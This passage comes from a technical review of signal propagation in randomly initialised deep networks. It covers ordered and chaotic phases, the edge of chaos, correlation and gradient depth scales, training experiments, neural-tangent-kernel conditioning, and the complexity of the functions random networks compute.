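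| 3.0 | 1.0 | 9 | 5.3, exploding | about 1.7 × 10⁸ |

At a weight variance of 1.0, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.6 end with 1 − c at about 4 × 10⁻¹³. Their pre-activations then differ by roughly one part in a million, which is not far above the rounding error of the single-precision arithmetic many networks use. The table lists the square of the gradient's size, so the gradient itself is a millionth of its size at the top.

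The signal and gradient degrade much less at 1.5. The correlation reaches about 0.9996, and the gradient falls to 4 per cent of its original size. A depth of 100 layers is 6.2 correlation depths, close to the limit of about 6 that Schoenholz and colleagues found in their training runs.

At 3.0 the gradient grows 13,000-fold. No single learning rate would suit both the top and bottom layers, because one small enough for the bottom layer would leave the top layer almost unchanged. The pair's correlation is within 0.00001 of its final value of 0.30, so it retains almost no information about how similar the inputs were.

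### Measured gradients in a 240-layer network

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the gradient theory on random networks with 240 layers and 300 neurons per layer. They used images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. They recorded the squared norm of the weight gradient in every layer for weight variances from 1 to 4.

On a logarithmic scale, the gradient norms formed nearly straight lines over many orders of magnitude, falling towards the input in the ordered phase and rising in the chaotic phase. With a bias variance of 0.05, the recursion predicts that 240 layers shrink the squared gradient by a factor of about 10²⁹ at a weight variance of 1 and enlarge it by about 10³¹ at 4. Depth scales fitted to the measured lines agreed well with 1/|ln χ₁|. This agreement is stronger evidence than iterating the maps, because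 these networks had finite width, used the same weights in the forward and backward passes, and computed their gradients from an actual loss.

The agreement was worse near the boundary, which the paper attributes mainly to finite width. Caesar's later calculation makes that explanation plausible. On the infinite-width boundary at a bias variance of 0.05, the squared gradient in a typical network of width 300 should shrink by a factor of e about every 180 layers, whereas mean-field theory predicts no change. Away from the boundary, this effect is negligible compared with the much faster exponential change.

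*On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks of width 256 whose critical weight variance is 2, as it is for ReLU networks. The norm of the Jacobian changed exponentially with depth at weight variances of 0.5 and 4, and more slowly than exponentially at 2.

### Diagnosing a real network

The same quantities are easy to log in a network whose phase cannot be calculated, for instance because it mixes several kinds of layer. *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets* (2021) recommends plotting activation statistics against depth before training and notes that practitioners rarely do this. Its plots cover only the forward pass, so gradients have to be logged separately.

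Before the first training step, pass a batch of inputs through the network and record the signal size at each layer. Then record the correlation for two kinds of pair: unrelated inputs, and an input paired with a slightly perturbed copy of itself. The perturbed copy matters because unrelated inputs may happen to start near c*. Their correlation would then stay flat even in a strongly chaotic network, which looks like the edge of chaos. Finally, backpropagate the loss and record the squared norm of the gradient with respect to each layer's pre-activations. In a fully connected network the combinations to look for are:

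| Signal size going up | Correlation going up | Gradient going down | Indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| settles | all pairs approach 1 exponentially | shrinks at the same rate as 1 − c | ordered phase |
| settles | all pairs approach one value below 1 | grows | chaotic phase |
| settles | perturbed copies barely change; unrelated pairs approach 1 ever more slowly | roughly constant | near the edge of chaos |
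| shrinks towards zero | may stay well below 1 | shrinks | weights too small, with no biases to maintain the signal |
| keeps growing | approaches 1 | grows | ReLU without biases, weight variance above 2 |

Correlation alone is not enough, as the last row shows, because a ReLU network without biases makes inputs more alike at every weight variance. Its correlations therefore look ordered even when its gradients explode. A sudden jump in an otherwise smooth curve suggests that one layer is badly scaled, often because its weight variance was divided by the wrong number of inputs.

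The slopes of the curves give the depth scales. If the squared gradient norm falls from 0.004 at layer 60 to 0.0003 at layer 20, its natural logarithm falls by 2.59 over 40 layers, or 0.065 per layer. That corresponds to a χ₁ of 0.94 and a gradient scale of 15 layers. Many programs report the norm itself, whose logarithm changes half as fast, so forgetting to square it doubles the apparent scale. The estimate is more reliable if it leaves out the first few layers, where the signal size is still settling, and averages the logarithms over several random initialisations, since a few unusual networks can dominate an average of the raw values.

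One can also measure the gain between two layers without a loss function. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, built a numerical test for criticality that needs little compute and uses the derivatives of one layer's pre-activations with respect to an earlier layer's. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) uses the same measure, which is the sum of these squared derivatives, averaged over random weights and divided by the number of pre-activations in a layer. For neighbouring layers of a wide fully connected network, it equals χ₁, so gradients shrink when it is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

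Numerical errors can make these measurements unreliable in very deep networks. Combette and colleagues found in sine networks with Gaussian weights that the singular values of the Jacobian from input to output spread out with depth until they reached machine precision, after which the computed values were unreliable. To avoid this problem, Caesar follows a single random vector, rescales it to unit length after every layer and adds up the logarithms of the scaling factors. The correlation c also becomes inaccurate for nearly identical inputs, because single precision cannot resolve a difference from 1 much below 10⁻⁷. Dividing the mean squared difference between the two sets of pre-activations by twice the signal size gives 1 − c directly and remains accurate for much smaller differences.

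## Checking the prediction against training runs

The depth scales describe untrained networks. Schoenholz and colleagues connected them to training by hypothesising that gradient descent can train a random network only if information about the inputs can travel forward through all its layers and information about the gradients can travel back. They expected both to be possible only when the depth L is not much larger than the correlation depth ξ_c. Since ξ_c does not depend on the data, the same limit should apply to every dataset.

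The hypothesis states a necessary condition for training. It rules out training networks much deeper than ξ_c, but leaves open the possibility that shallower ones also fail to train. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that random networks are trainable "precisely when information can travel through them", which would make the condition sufficient as well.

### The training runs of 2016

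Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks with depths from 10 to 300 layers, weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained each network with either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, or RMSProp, which also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

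To choose the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, they searched from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in factors of ten. They settled on 10⁻³ for SGD in networks of up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for SGD in deeper ones, and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp. They then mapped the accuracy on the training images against depth and weight variance in four settings:

| Dataset | Method | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 200 |
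| MNIST | SGD | 14,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 2,000 |
| MNIST | RMSProp | 300 |

"Deep Information Propagation" drew curves over the first map at one, two and up to six correlation depths. Networks appeared trainable up to about L = 6ξ_c, where differences in correlation have shrunk by a factor of about 400. The same curve roughly matched the trainable region in the other three maps, with no obvious dependence on the dataset, the training time or the training method. Networks closer to the edge of chaos also seemed to learn faster. Successful networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached 98 per cent accuracy on new images for MNIST and 55 per cent for CIFAR-10.

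For the example network, the rule gives a maximum depth of about 22 layers at a weight variance of 1.0 and 95 layers at 1.5. On the chaotic side, at 3.0, it gives a little over 50. The choice of weight variance matters far more in very deep networks. A 300-layer network needs a correlation depth of at least 50 layers, which restricts the weight variance to within about 0.1 of the critical value, 1.76. A 20-layer network needs a correlation depth of only 3.3 layers, which any weight variance from 1.0 to 3.0 provides.

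### What these runs leave open

Schoenholz and colleagues got the number 6 by comparing curves with a map, and wrote that it would be interesting to understand why it works. They once call 6ξ_c "twice the predicted depth scale", which seems to be a slip. A different accuracy threshold or a much longer run might give another number, because after a fixed number of steps a network that learns slowly looks the same as one that cannot learn.

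The learning rate is a more serious problem. Schoenholz and colleagues varied it with depth and method but not with weight variance, so some networks may have failed only because their steps were too large. Their maps also show accuracy on the training data, which is weak evidence of accuracy on new images. All the networks were plain fully connected networks. Schoenholz and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover unbounded activation functions such as ReLU and would need to be extended to cover convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

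Xiao and colleagues cite a counterexample from 2017, in which Philipp and colleagues trained deep tanh networks whose correlations had already reached their final value. These networks fitted their training data but failed on new data. Strictly speaking, the 2016 condition is therefore not necessary for fitting a training set. Explaining such cases requires a theory of training itself.

### The neural tangent kernel

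Suppose a network has a single output, f(x), and takes one small gradient step to improve its answer for a training example x′. Since all inputs share the same weights, the step also changes the output for every other input x. The change is proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all the parameters θ. This function of two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. If Θ(x, x′) is large, learning about x′ strongly affects the output for x, and if it is zero, the output for x stays the same. To keep the sum finite as the width grows, Xiao and colleagues write each weight as σ_w/√N times a standard Gaussian variable and treat that variable as the parameter.

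In 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel of an infinitely wide network is the same for every random draw of the weights and stays constant during training. This makes training with a squared-error loss exactly solvable. For m training examples, the kernel is an m × m matrix, and each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the examples that shrinks without changing shape. After time t at learning rate η, a pattern with eigenvalue λ is e^(−ηλt) times its initial size.

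The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits the learning rate to about 2/λ_max, since larger steps overshoot. At that rate, the slowest pattern to learn takes a number of steps proportional to λ_max/λ_min, the condition number of the matrix. When the condition number is huge, the network learns some patterns immediately and others practically never. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the condition number as their measure of trainability.

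### Conditioning in each phase

The kernel grows layer by layer according to

Θ_next(x, x′) = q* c_next + s Θ(x, x′)

where s is the slope of the correlation map at the current correlation of the two inputs. The first term comes from the weights and biases of the new layer, and the second carries forward the contribution of all the layers below. For an input paired with itself, c is 1 and s is χ₁.

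In the chaotic phase, χ₁ exceeds 1, so the matrix entries that pair an input with itself grow exponentially. The entries that pair two different inputs settle at a finite value because the slope at c* is below 1. The matrix therefore approaches a large multiple of the identity, whose eigenvalues are all equal, so its condition number approaches 1.

In the ordered phase, every entry of the matrix approaches the same value, q*/(1 − χ₁). A matrix of equal entries has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which corresponds to the pattern in which all the errors are equal. The network can therefore learn the average label quickly, but the eigenvalues that determine how fast it learns to tell examples apart shrink roughly as ℓχ₁^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, so the condition number grows exponentially with depth.

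The edge of chaos lies between these extremes. The entry for an input with itself is ℓq*, since each layer adds q* and χ₁ is 1. For two different inputs, one can use Caesar's expansion of the correlation map. With χ₁ = 1 it gives 1 − c ≈ 1/(κℓ) at large depth, where κ is the curvature, and so a slope of 1 − 2/ℓ. If the entry grows as aℓ, the recursion requires

a(ℓ + 1) = q* + (1 − 2/ℓ) aℓ

and therefore a = q*/3. The kernel between different inputs is a third of the kernel of an input with itself. A matrix with these entries has one eigenvalue of (m + 2)ℓq*/3 and m − 1 eigenvalues of 2ℓq*/3. Their ratio, (m + 2)/2, does not depend on depth. For 1,000 training images it is 501.

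| Phase | Kernel of an input with itself | Kernel of two different inputs | Condition number | Largest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | constant | the same constant | grows exponentially with depth | roughly constant |
| edge of chaos | ℓq* | ℓq*/3 | (m + 2)/2 | falls as 1/ℓ |
| chaotic | grows as χ₁^ℓ | constant | approaches 1 | falls exponentially |

Xiao and colleagues checked these limits by computing exact infinite-width kernels for small sets of random inputs. Their activation function was the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh. The condition numbers approached the predicted values in all three cases.

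The calculation suggests why a multiple of ξ_c limits training in the ordered phase. If we ignore the slowly varying factor ℓ, each additional correlation depth multiplies the required number of steps by e. Six correlation depths multiply it by 400, which is feasible, but twelve multiply it by 160,000. The same reasoning implies that the factor of 6 should increase with training time. Going from 200 to 14,000 steps should add about four correlation depths, but Schoenholz and colleagues reported no obvious dependence. The kernel theory assumes infinite width and a squared-error loss, so it need not match their runs closely, but it suggests that 6 is a rough guide for runs of ordinary length.

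### Fitting the training data and predicting new data

The kernel also determines the trained network's expected output on a new input. This output is a weighted combination of the training labels, and the weights depend on the kernel between the new input and each training input. If those kernel values are the same for every new input, the network's expected output is the same for all of them.

In a deep chaotic network, the kernel between a new input and a training input stays bounded, while the kernel of each training input with itself explodes. The network can therefore fit every training example without affecting its output on other inputs. If the labels are centred on zero, its predictions for new inputs shrink towards zero roughly as (χ_c*/χ₁)^ℓ, where χ_c* is the slope of the correlation map at c*. For the example network at a weight variance of 3.0, this ratio is 0.74, so predictions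 shrink by a factor of e about every 3.3 layers. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which assign unrelated codes to similar inputs.

A deep ordered network should generalise whenever training succeeds, because its predictions for new inputs approach a limit that still depends on the data. However, training takes exponentially long. On the edge of chaos, the predictions shrink only as 1/ℓ. Xiao and colleagues say this is why networks with thousands of layers could still generalise when initialised there.

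They tested the theory by training convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a grid of 20 depths and 20 weight variances. Unlike in the 2016 runs, each network had its own learning rate, a tenth of its theoretical maximum. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network fitted the training images perfectly but was only about 10 per cent accurate on new ones, the same as guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth while generalisation improved. The predicted depth scales captured both limits.

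The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement with the 2016 runs, in which very deep chaotic networks did not train. Over 100 layers at a weight variance of 3.0, the largest eigenvalue grows by a factor of nearly a billion, and the largest usable learning rate falls by the same factor. Schoenholz and colleagues searched no lower than 10⁻⁶. With a smaller rate, these networks would still have been of no practical use, because they would only have memorised the training set.

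Convolutional networks often end with average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image before the last layer. Xiao and colleagues calculated that pooling over d positions makes the condition number about d times larger in the ordered phase and on its edge, and makes a chaotic network's predictions d times larger. Pooling should therefore make ordered networks harder to train and help chaotic ones generalise at somewhat greater depths. In calculations for infinitely wide networks, they found a strip of the ordered phase where networks without pooling had much higher test accuracy, even though pooling is usually thought to help.

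Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel often fails to describe real networks, for instance when the network is too narrow or the learning rate too large. The kernel then changes during training, and the network may learn useful features that the theory leaves out. Generalisation at moderate depth also depends on how strongly the randomly initialised network is biased towards simple functions.

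### Measuring the loss of information directly

Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested the link between information and trainability without relying on the correlation map. They took an untrained network and, for each layer, trained a small one-layer network to recover that layer's input from its output. They then chained these decoders to reconstruct the original image from any depth. If different images give the same blurred reconstruction, the decoders can no longer recover what distinguished them.

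They measured this loss, which they call reconstruction entropy, in two ways. First, they compared each reconstruction with the original image and recorded the cutoff, the layer beyond which the difference stops changing. A network deeper than its cutoff should be untrainable. Second, they took the reconstructions of 100 different images and measured how much each pixel varied among them. This variation is close to zero when the information has been lost.

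The test of the cutoff used tanh networks of up to 100 layers, trained on MNIST for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Each hidden layer had 784 neurons except the last, which had 400, and the bias variance was again 0.05. The cutoff reached the full depth of the network at about the weight variances where the deepest networks trained successfully. In untrained networks with 200 layers, the second measure showed little loss of information near the theoretical critical weight variance of 1.76. The results were similar when the input was white noise instead of images, which supports the idea that the limit comes from the network rather than the dataset.

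The exact cutoff is less convincing evidence because it depends on how small a change counts as no change. Thurn and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched their training results, so this method also has a fitted number. The threshold mattered more in the chaotic phase, where information disappeared gradually and a little remained even in deep layers. They suggest that very long training can use what remains, which may be why the apparent limit on the chaotic side depends so much on training time.

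Predicting trainability took about 29 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for one epoch of training the full network. Thurn and colleagues estimate that this cuts the time by a factor of about 100, because the trainable region in the 2016 experiments became visible after 300 epochs. But the relevant plot in the 2016 paper is for 304 steps of SGD, not 300 epochs. With 60,000 training images and ordinary batch sizes, an epoch takes hundreds of steps, so the saving in that case would be far smaller. For a plain tanh network, the formulas are even faster than this method. The method is more useful for architectures whose phase nobody knows how to calculate.

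### Other predictors of successful training

A network close to the edge of chaos may still fail to learn. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) applies a theory of cascading brain activity to deep networks and trains networks from different initialisations. The networks' susceptibility, or how strongly they respond to a small disturbance, predicted learning more reliably than their distance from the critical point.

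The steady signal size can also affect training. *How Controlling the Variance can Improve Training Stability of Sparsely Activated DNNs* (2026) studies activation functions that are zero around the origin, so that most neurons are silent for any given input. Controlling the signal size sped up training and raised accuracy in fully connected networks with 100 layers of 300 neurons and in 50-layer convolutional networks, even with 90 per cent of the hidden neurons silent. This could not have been predicted from the correlation depth alone, because two networks on the edge of chaos can have different signal sizes.

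In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) make a much broader claim. They examined 80 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier they calculated a Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the network stretches a small change in its input, divided by the number of layers. An exponent of zero counts as critical. All the networks had positive exponents, and those with exponents closer to zero tended to be more accurate. In statistical models of accuracy, this exponent and a related measure of how activity grows through the network explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variation, compared with 7 to 20 per cent for measures of network size.

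These results do not test the 2016 hypothesis, because they describe networks after training and do not include the initial weight variance. The exponent also differs from the stretch factor χ₁ because it measures only the direction that the network stretches most, whereas χ₁ averages over all directions. A network exactly on the edge of chaos can therefore have a positive exponent. Better architectures and training methods arrived over the same years, so the correlation alone cannot show that critical dynamics made the networks more accurate.

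Vock and Meisel also trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, adding a penalty to the loss when the exponent moved away from a target value. Accuracy improved for all four initialisation schemes they tried. It was highest when the target was zero and the penalty modest, and lower when the target was −0.2 or 0.2. If the benefit came only from making the network less sensitive to its input, −0.2 should have worked better than zero.

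In another experiment, networks learned 2,000 two-class ImageNet tasks in succession. With ordinary training, they gradually lost accuracy as the exponent rose, and the penalty largely prevented both changes. This is good evidence that controlling sensitivity during training can help. But the 6ξ_c rule hardly restricts the initial weights of a network with only two hidden layers, so the benefit must have a different explanation from the one Schoenholz and colleagues proposed for very deep networks.

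### A fractal boundary in narrow networks

In mean-field theory, the edge of chaos is a smooth curve. In *Revisiting deep information propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it is much more irregular in narrow networks. They passed two random inputs through untrained networks with 1,000 layers and recorded the distance between the resulting pre-activations over a fine grid of σ_w and σ_b. With 1,000 neurons per layer, fully connected and convolutional networks had almost the same boundary, close to the theoretical one. With 100 neurons per layer, the boundary broke up into intricate patterns, and zooming in revealed further detail.

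To measure this irregularity, D'Inverno and colleagues estimated the boundary's box dimension, which describes how the number of small squares needed to cover it grows as the squares shrink. When the sides of the squares are halved, a smooth curve (dimension 1) needs twice as many and a filled area (dimension 2) needs four times as many. The estimate was about 1.85 for fully connected networks, or 3.6 times as many squares at each halving, and about 1.8 for convolutional ones. For gradients travelling backwards through 400 layers of 50 neurons, it was about 1.6. These values may be somewhat high, because they depend on the distance at which two signals count as different, and for the forward boundaries the researchers reported the largest dimension over a range of such distances.

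Near the boundary, a tiny change in weight variance can move a particular narrow network from one phase to the other and back again. However, the networks studied were extreme, with ten times as many layers as neurons per layer, and none were trained. Pairs of unrelated inputs and pairs of nearly identical inputs still behaved differently after 10 layers, and fell into the same two phases only in much deeper networks.

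In 2024 Sohl-Dickstein varied the learning rates of a network with one hidden layer and found a fractal boundary between runs that converged and runs that diverged. In 2025 Torkamandi found similar patterns in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Both studies varied learning rates rather than weight variance, so it remains unclear whether the irregular edge of chaos affects which networks train. Caesar's 2026 training runs address the more practical question of whether shifting the initial weight variance to allow for finite width improves training.

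## The functions a random network computes in each phase

### Possible functions and typical functions

Training starts from the function that the random weights compute, and the phase largely determines what that function looks like. The phase does not restrict what the network could compute with other weights, because a Gaussian distribution gives every setting of the weights a non-zero probability density, however small its variance. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) note in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that a random network could in principle compute anything its architecture allows, but some of those functions are very unlikely.

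A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, so the number of regions is one measure of the range of functions it can compute. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) proved that with m inputs and n layers of k neurons, this number is at most of order k^(mn), whatever the weights and therefore whatever their variance. For two inputs and ten layers of 100 neurons, that is about 10⁴⁰. Earlier researchers had designed weights by hand that come close to such limits, but there was no evidence that trained networks resemble these constructions. Raghu and colleagues, and Poole and colleagues in a companion paper, therefore studied how complicated a function typical random weights produce, which does depend on the phase.

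### A circle on its way through the layers

Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through their simulated tanh networks to see more of the function than its values at two inputs. They chose the circle's radius so that every signal already had its steady size, q*. They projected the pre-activations in layers 5 and 10 onto the three directions of greatest variance.

In the ordered phase, a circle of inputs contracts towards a single point as it passes through the layers. Each neuron deep in the network then gives almost the same output for every input on the circle, so the network computes a nearly constant function. In the chaotic phase, the circle becomes a longer, more tangled loop that spreads over many more dimensions than the original two. A neuron's output then rises and falls repeatedly as the input goes round the circle once.

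The stretch factor gives the change in length, since neighbouring points on the loop are close together. If g is the squared speed at which the pre-activations move as the angle θ increases, averaged over the neurons, then

g_next = χ₁ g

and the length of the loop changes by a factor of √χ₁ per layer. With a bias variance of 0.05 and a weight variance of 3.0, this factor is 1.10, so the loop is 6.7 times as long after 20 layers and about 115 times as long after 50.

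### Why stretching does not flatten the curve

Length alone is a poor measure of a curve's complexity. Enlarging a circle tenfold makes it ten times as long, but its curvature (1 divided by the radius) falls to a tenth and its shape stays the same. A better measure is the total turning, the angle through which the direction of travel rotates along the curve, which is 2π for a circle of any size. Poole and colleagues call it the length of the curve under the Gauss map, which sends each point to the direction of travel there.

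A tanh network stretches the loop and bends it at the same time. Consider a short straight piece, along which each pre-activation changes at a constant rate v. After the activation function, the rate is φ′v and no longer constant. It changes at the rate φ″v², because the slope of tanh varies. The weights of the next layer mix these accelerations, and their mean square is

σ_w² E[φ″²] E[v⁴] = 3χ₂ g²,  where χ₂ = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* z)²]

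The 3 appears because v is Gaussian across the neurons with variance g, and the fourth power of such a variable averages 3g². Squared curvature is squared acceleration divided by the fourth power of the speed, which is now (χ₁g)², so the straight piece acquires a squared curvature of 3χ₂/χ₁². If the piece was already curved, stretching reduces its old squared curvature by a factor of χ₁. With κ for the curvature, in units that remove its dependence on width, the recursion is

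κ²_next = κ²/χ₁ + 3χ₂/χ₁²

In a linear network, χ₂ is zero and only the first term remains, so stretching flattens the curve. In a chaotic tanh network, each layer adds new curvature as the old curvature fades, and κ² settles at 3χ₂/(χ₁(χ₁ − 1)). For a weight variance of 3.0, χ₂ is 0.82, and the radius of curvature falls from 1.2 to a steady 0.32. From then on the loop gets longer without getting straighter, and it has to fold back on itself repeatedly because all its points stay at the same distance from the origin.

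The abstract of the 2016 paper states that "global curvature" grows exponentially with depth. This means the total turning, since the curvature at a typical point levels off. The squared rate of turning is κ²g, and the two recursions show that each layer increases it by 3χ₂g/χ₁. For the example network, the results are:

| Weight variance σ_w² | Length after 20 layers | Length after 50 layers | Turns after 20 layers | Turns after 50 layers |
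|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1.76 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.7 | 115 | 25 | 430 |

Lengths are given as multiples of the original circle's length, and turning is measured in radians, so one full turn is 2π. In the ordered phase, the turning levels off because once the loop is tiny, tanh is nearly linear across it and each layer only shrinks it. On the edge of chaos, the length stays constant and the turning grows as the square root of depth.

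Simulated networks closely followed the recursions for length, curvature and turning. Two-dimensional plots of the loop can mislead because its bends appear to get tighter in deeper layers. Poole and colleagues attribute this appearance to projecting a high-dimensional curve onto two dimensions.

### One hidden layer compared with many

Could a shallow network produce an equally long curve if it were wide enough? Poole and colleagues proved an upper bound for one hidden layer of N₁ neurons. Suppose the activation function never decreases and its values span a range R. Suppose also that along the input curve, the rate of change of any weighted sum of the inputs switches sign at most s times. Then for every choice of weights and biases, the curve of hidden activations has length at most

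N₁ (1 + s) R

The bound holds because the length cannot exceed the sum of the distances that the individual neurons' outputs travel. Each output changes direction at most s times, since the output of a non-decreasing activation function changes direction only when its pre-activation does. Each output's path therefore has at most 1 + s stretches in a single direction, none longer than R.

On a circle, each tanh neuron's output rises once and falls once, changing by at most 4 in total, so the length of the hidden-layer curve is at most 4N₁. Dividing by √N₁, as in the deep case, gives a bound of 4√N₁. The paper prints 2√N₁, which doesn't follow from its formula, but the argument does not depend on the constant. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the normalised length is at most about 126. The curve in the chaotic example network exceeds this length after about 35 layers. Another 36 layers multiply its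 length by more than 30, and a shallow network would need a thousand times as many neurons to match that increase.

The theorem is somewhat weaker than the abstract's conclusion that no shallow network can efficiently compute these deep random functions. It limits the length of the hidden curve, but a linear readout can multiply that curve by any constant, so a short hidden curve does not by itself rule out a complicated output. The theorem also requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

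A regression experiment by Poole and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They kept each network's random weights fixed and fitted only a linear readout of the output neurons to a random function of the angle θ. Deeper networks gave a closer fit. To find out why, they replaced the random function with sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency. Only the deep networks could reproduce the fast waves, and widening a network with one hidden layer to 10,000 neurons did not help. However, these shallow networks had random hidden weights, whereas the theorem covers the best possible ones. The test also measured how well each network fitted a set of sampled angles, not how well it predicted the function between them.

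### Decision boundaries and bumps

Suppose a linear classifier reads the last layer of a random network. Its decision boundary is flat in that layer, but the inputs that map to the boundary form a curved surface. To measure the curvature, Poole and colleagues moved random points by gradient descent until they lay on the boundary, then computed the first and second derivatives of the classifier's output. At each point the surface bends by different amounts in different directions. They tracked the four largest and four smallest of these curvatures, with opposite directions of bending given opposite signs, and found that the bending grew exponentially with the number of layers between the surface and the classifier. The untrained network therefore flattens a highly curved surface as it maps inputs to the last layer.

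These curvatures came from simulation, but Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) later derived exact formulas for the expected size of the boundary in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*. They studied infinitely wide networks whose inputs lie on a sphere and whose signals keep a constant size. For tanh, ReLU and similar activation functions, the expected size of the surface on which the output equals a given level is proportional to χ₁^(L/2). As the depth L increases, this size shrinks to zero in the ordered phase, stays constant on the edge of chaos and grows exponentially in the chaotic phase.

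On a circle, the formula gives the average number of points where the output crosses the level, which is 2χ₁^(L/2) for level zero. In the example network with a weight variance of 3.0, a neuron changes sign on average about 13 times around the circle after 20 layers and 230 times after 50. At a weight variance of 1.5, the average after 50 layers is 0.4, so most neurons have the same sign for every input on the circle.

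Networks of step functions, which jump between two values, do not fit this pattern. Di Lillo and colleagues proved that their boundaries are fractal at any depth. On an ordinary sphere, the boundary's dimension is 1.5 with one hidden layer, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three, approaching the surface's own dimension of 2. These fractals lie in the space of inputs and are unrelated to the fractal edge of chaos in narrow networks, which lies in the space of weight and bias variances.

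Di Lillo (2025), in *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks*, counted the output's critical points, which are its peaks, valleys and saddle points. If the inputs lie on a d-dimensional sphere and the activation function is smooth enough, the expected number grows with depth L as χ₁^(Ld/2) in the chaotic phase and as L^(d/2) on the edge between the phases. In the ordered phase it converges to a positive constant. A deep ordered network still has a few bumps, just as the shrinking loop keeps a few turns, but they are too shallow to change the output much. The theorem does not cover ReLU, and Di Lillo's simulations suggest that a ReLU network may have infinitely many critical points.

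### Trajectory length and a missing factor of 2

Raghu and colleagues measured complexity mainly by the length of the curve itself, which they called trajectory length. They proved lower bounds on its expected growth with depth for ReLU and for hard tanh, a version of tanh made of three straight segments. For wide hard-tanh networks with large weights and no biases, each layer multiplies the bound by a factor roughly proportional to √σ_w. Width has little effect on this factor. They also counted how often neurons switched from one straight segment to another as the input moved along a curve, and in experiments this count was proportional to the trajectory length.

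The ReLU bound was originally printed with a 2 missing from the denominator, an error that Hanin and colleagues found and the original authors confirmed. The printed bound implied that length grows by a factor of about σ_w per layer, and therefore explodes at the standard weight variance of 2. The corrected bound guarantees growth only for weight variances above 4. According to Hanin and colleagues, *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks* (2019) repeated the error when it extended the bound to networks with many missing connections.

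Hanin and colleagues then calculated the expected length at a weight variance of 2. If the input and output have the same dimension, the ratio of the final to the initial length is close to

exp(−(5/8) Σ 1/N_ℓ)

where N_ℓ is the width of hidden layer ℓ. For 50 hidden layers of 100 neurons the ratio is about 0.73, so the curve becomes slightly shorter. The variance of the length stays bounded too, which means that the average does not conceal a few networks with enormous curves.

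Length is a poor measure of complexity for ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network of depth L by a positive constant a multiplies its output by a^L. The curve's length changes by the same factor, but its shape and the sign of the output at every input stay the same. Rapid growth in length therefore indicates a large output in a ReLU network with large weights, whereas it indicates a complicated output in a bounded network such as tanh.

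### The Gaussian-process limit

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. If its mean is zero, its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between its values at x and x′, describes it completely. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) extended the result to any depth in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*. The result holds because each output is a sum of many independent random terms, which is also the reason behind the correlation map.

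No new calculation is needed to find the kernel. Once the signal sizes have settled, it is q* times the correlation that the correlation map gives for x and x′ at the last layer. What had been a description of two inputs is therefore a complete description of the random function, including how its values at thousands of inputs vary together. (This is not the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training changes the outputs.)

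Letting the depth go to infinity as well shows where each phase leads. In the ordered phase, K approaches q* for every pair of inputs. All the function's values then have the same variance and a correlation of 1, so the function is a constant, whose value varies from one random network to the next. In the chaotic phase, K stays at q* for an input paired with itself but approaches q*c* for any two different inputs. A function with this covariance has the form

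f(x) = √(q*c*) A + √(q*(1 − c*)) B(x)

where A is one standard Gaussian number shared by all inputs, and B(x) is a fresh, independent one for each input. With a weight variance of 3.0, the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.65 and the independent part 1.00. However close two inputs are, the value at one reveals no more about the value at the other than the value at a completely different input would.

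A network of finite depth is smooth and only approaches this limit. In the chaotic phase, each layer shortens the distance over which the output varies by a factor of √χ₁, so 50 layers of the example network shorten it about 115-fold. On the edge of chaos, an infinitely deep tanh network also computes a constant. Tanh networks approach this constant slowly as depth increases, and *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) gives expansions for the approach in powers of the depth.

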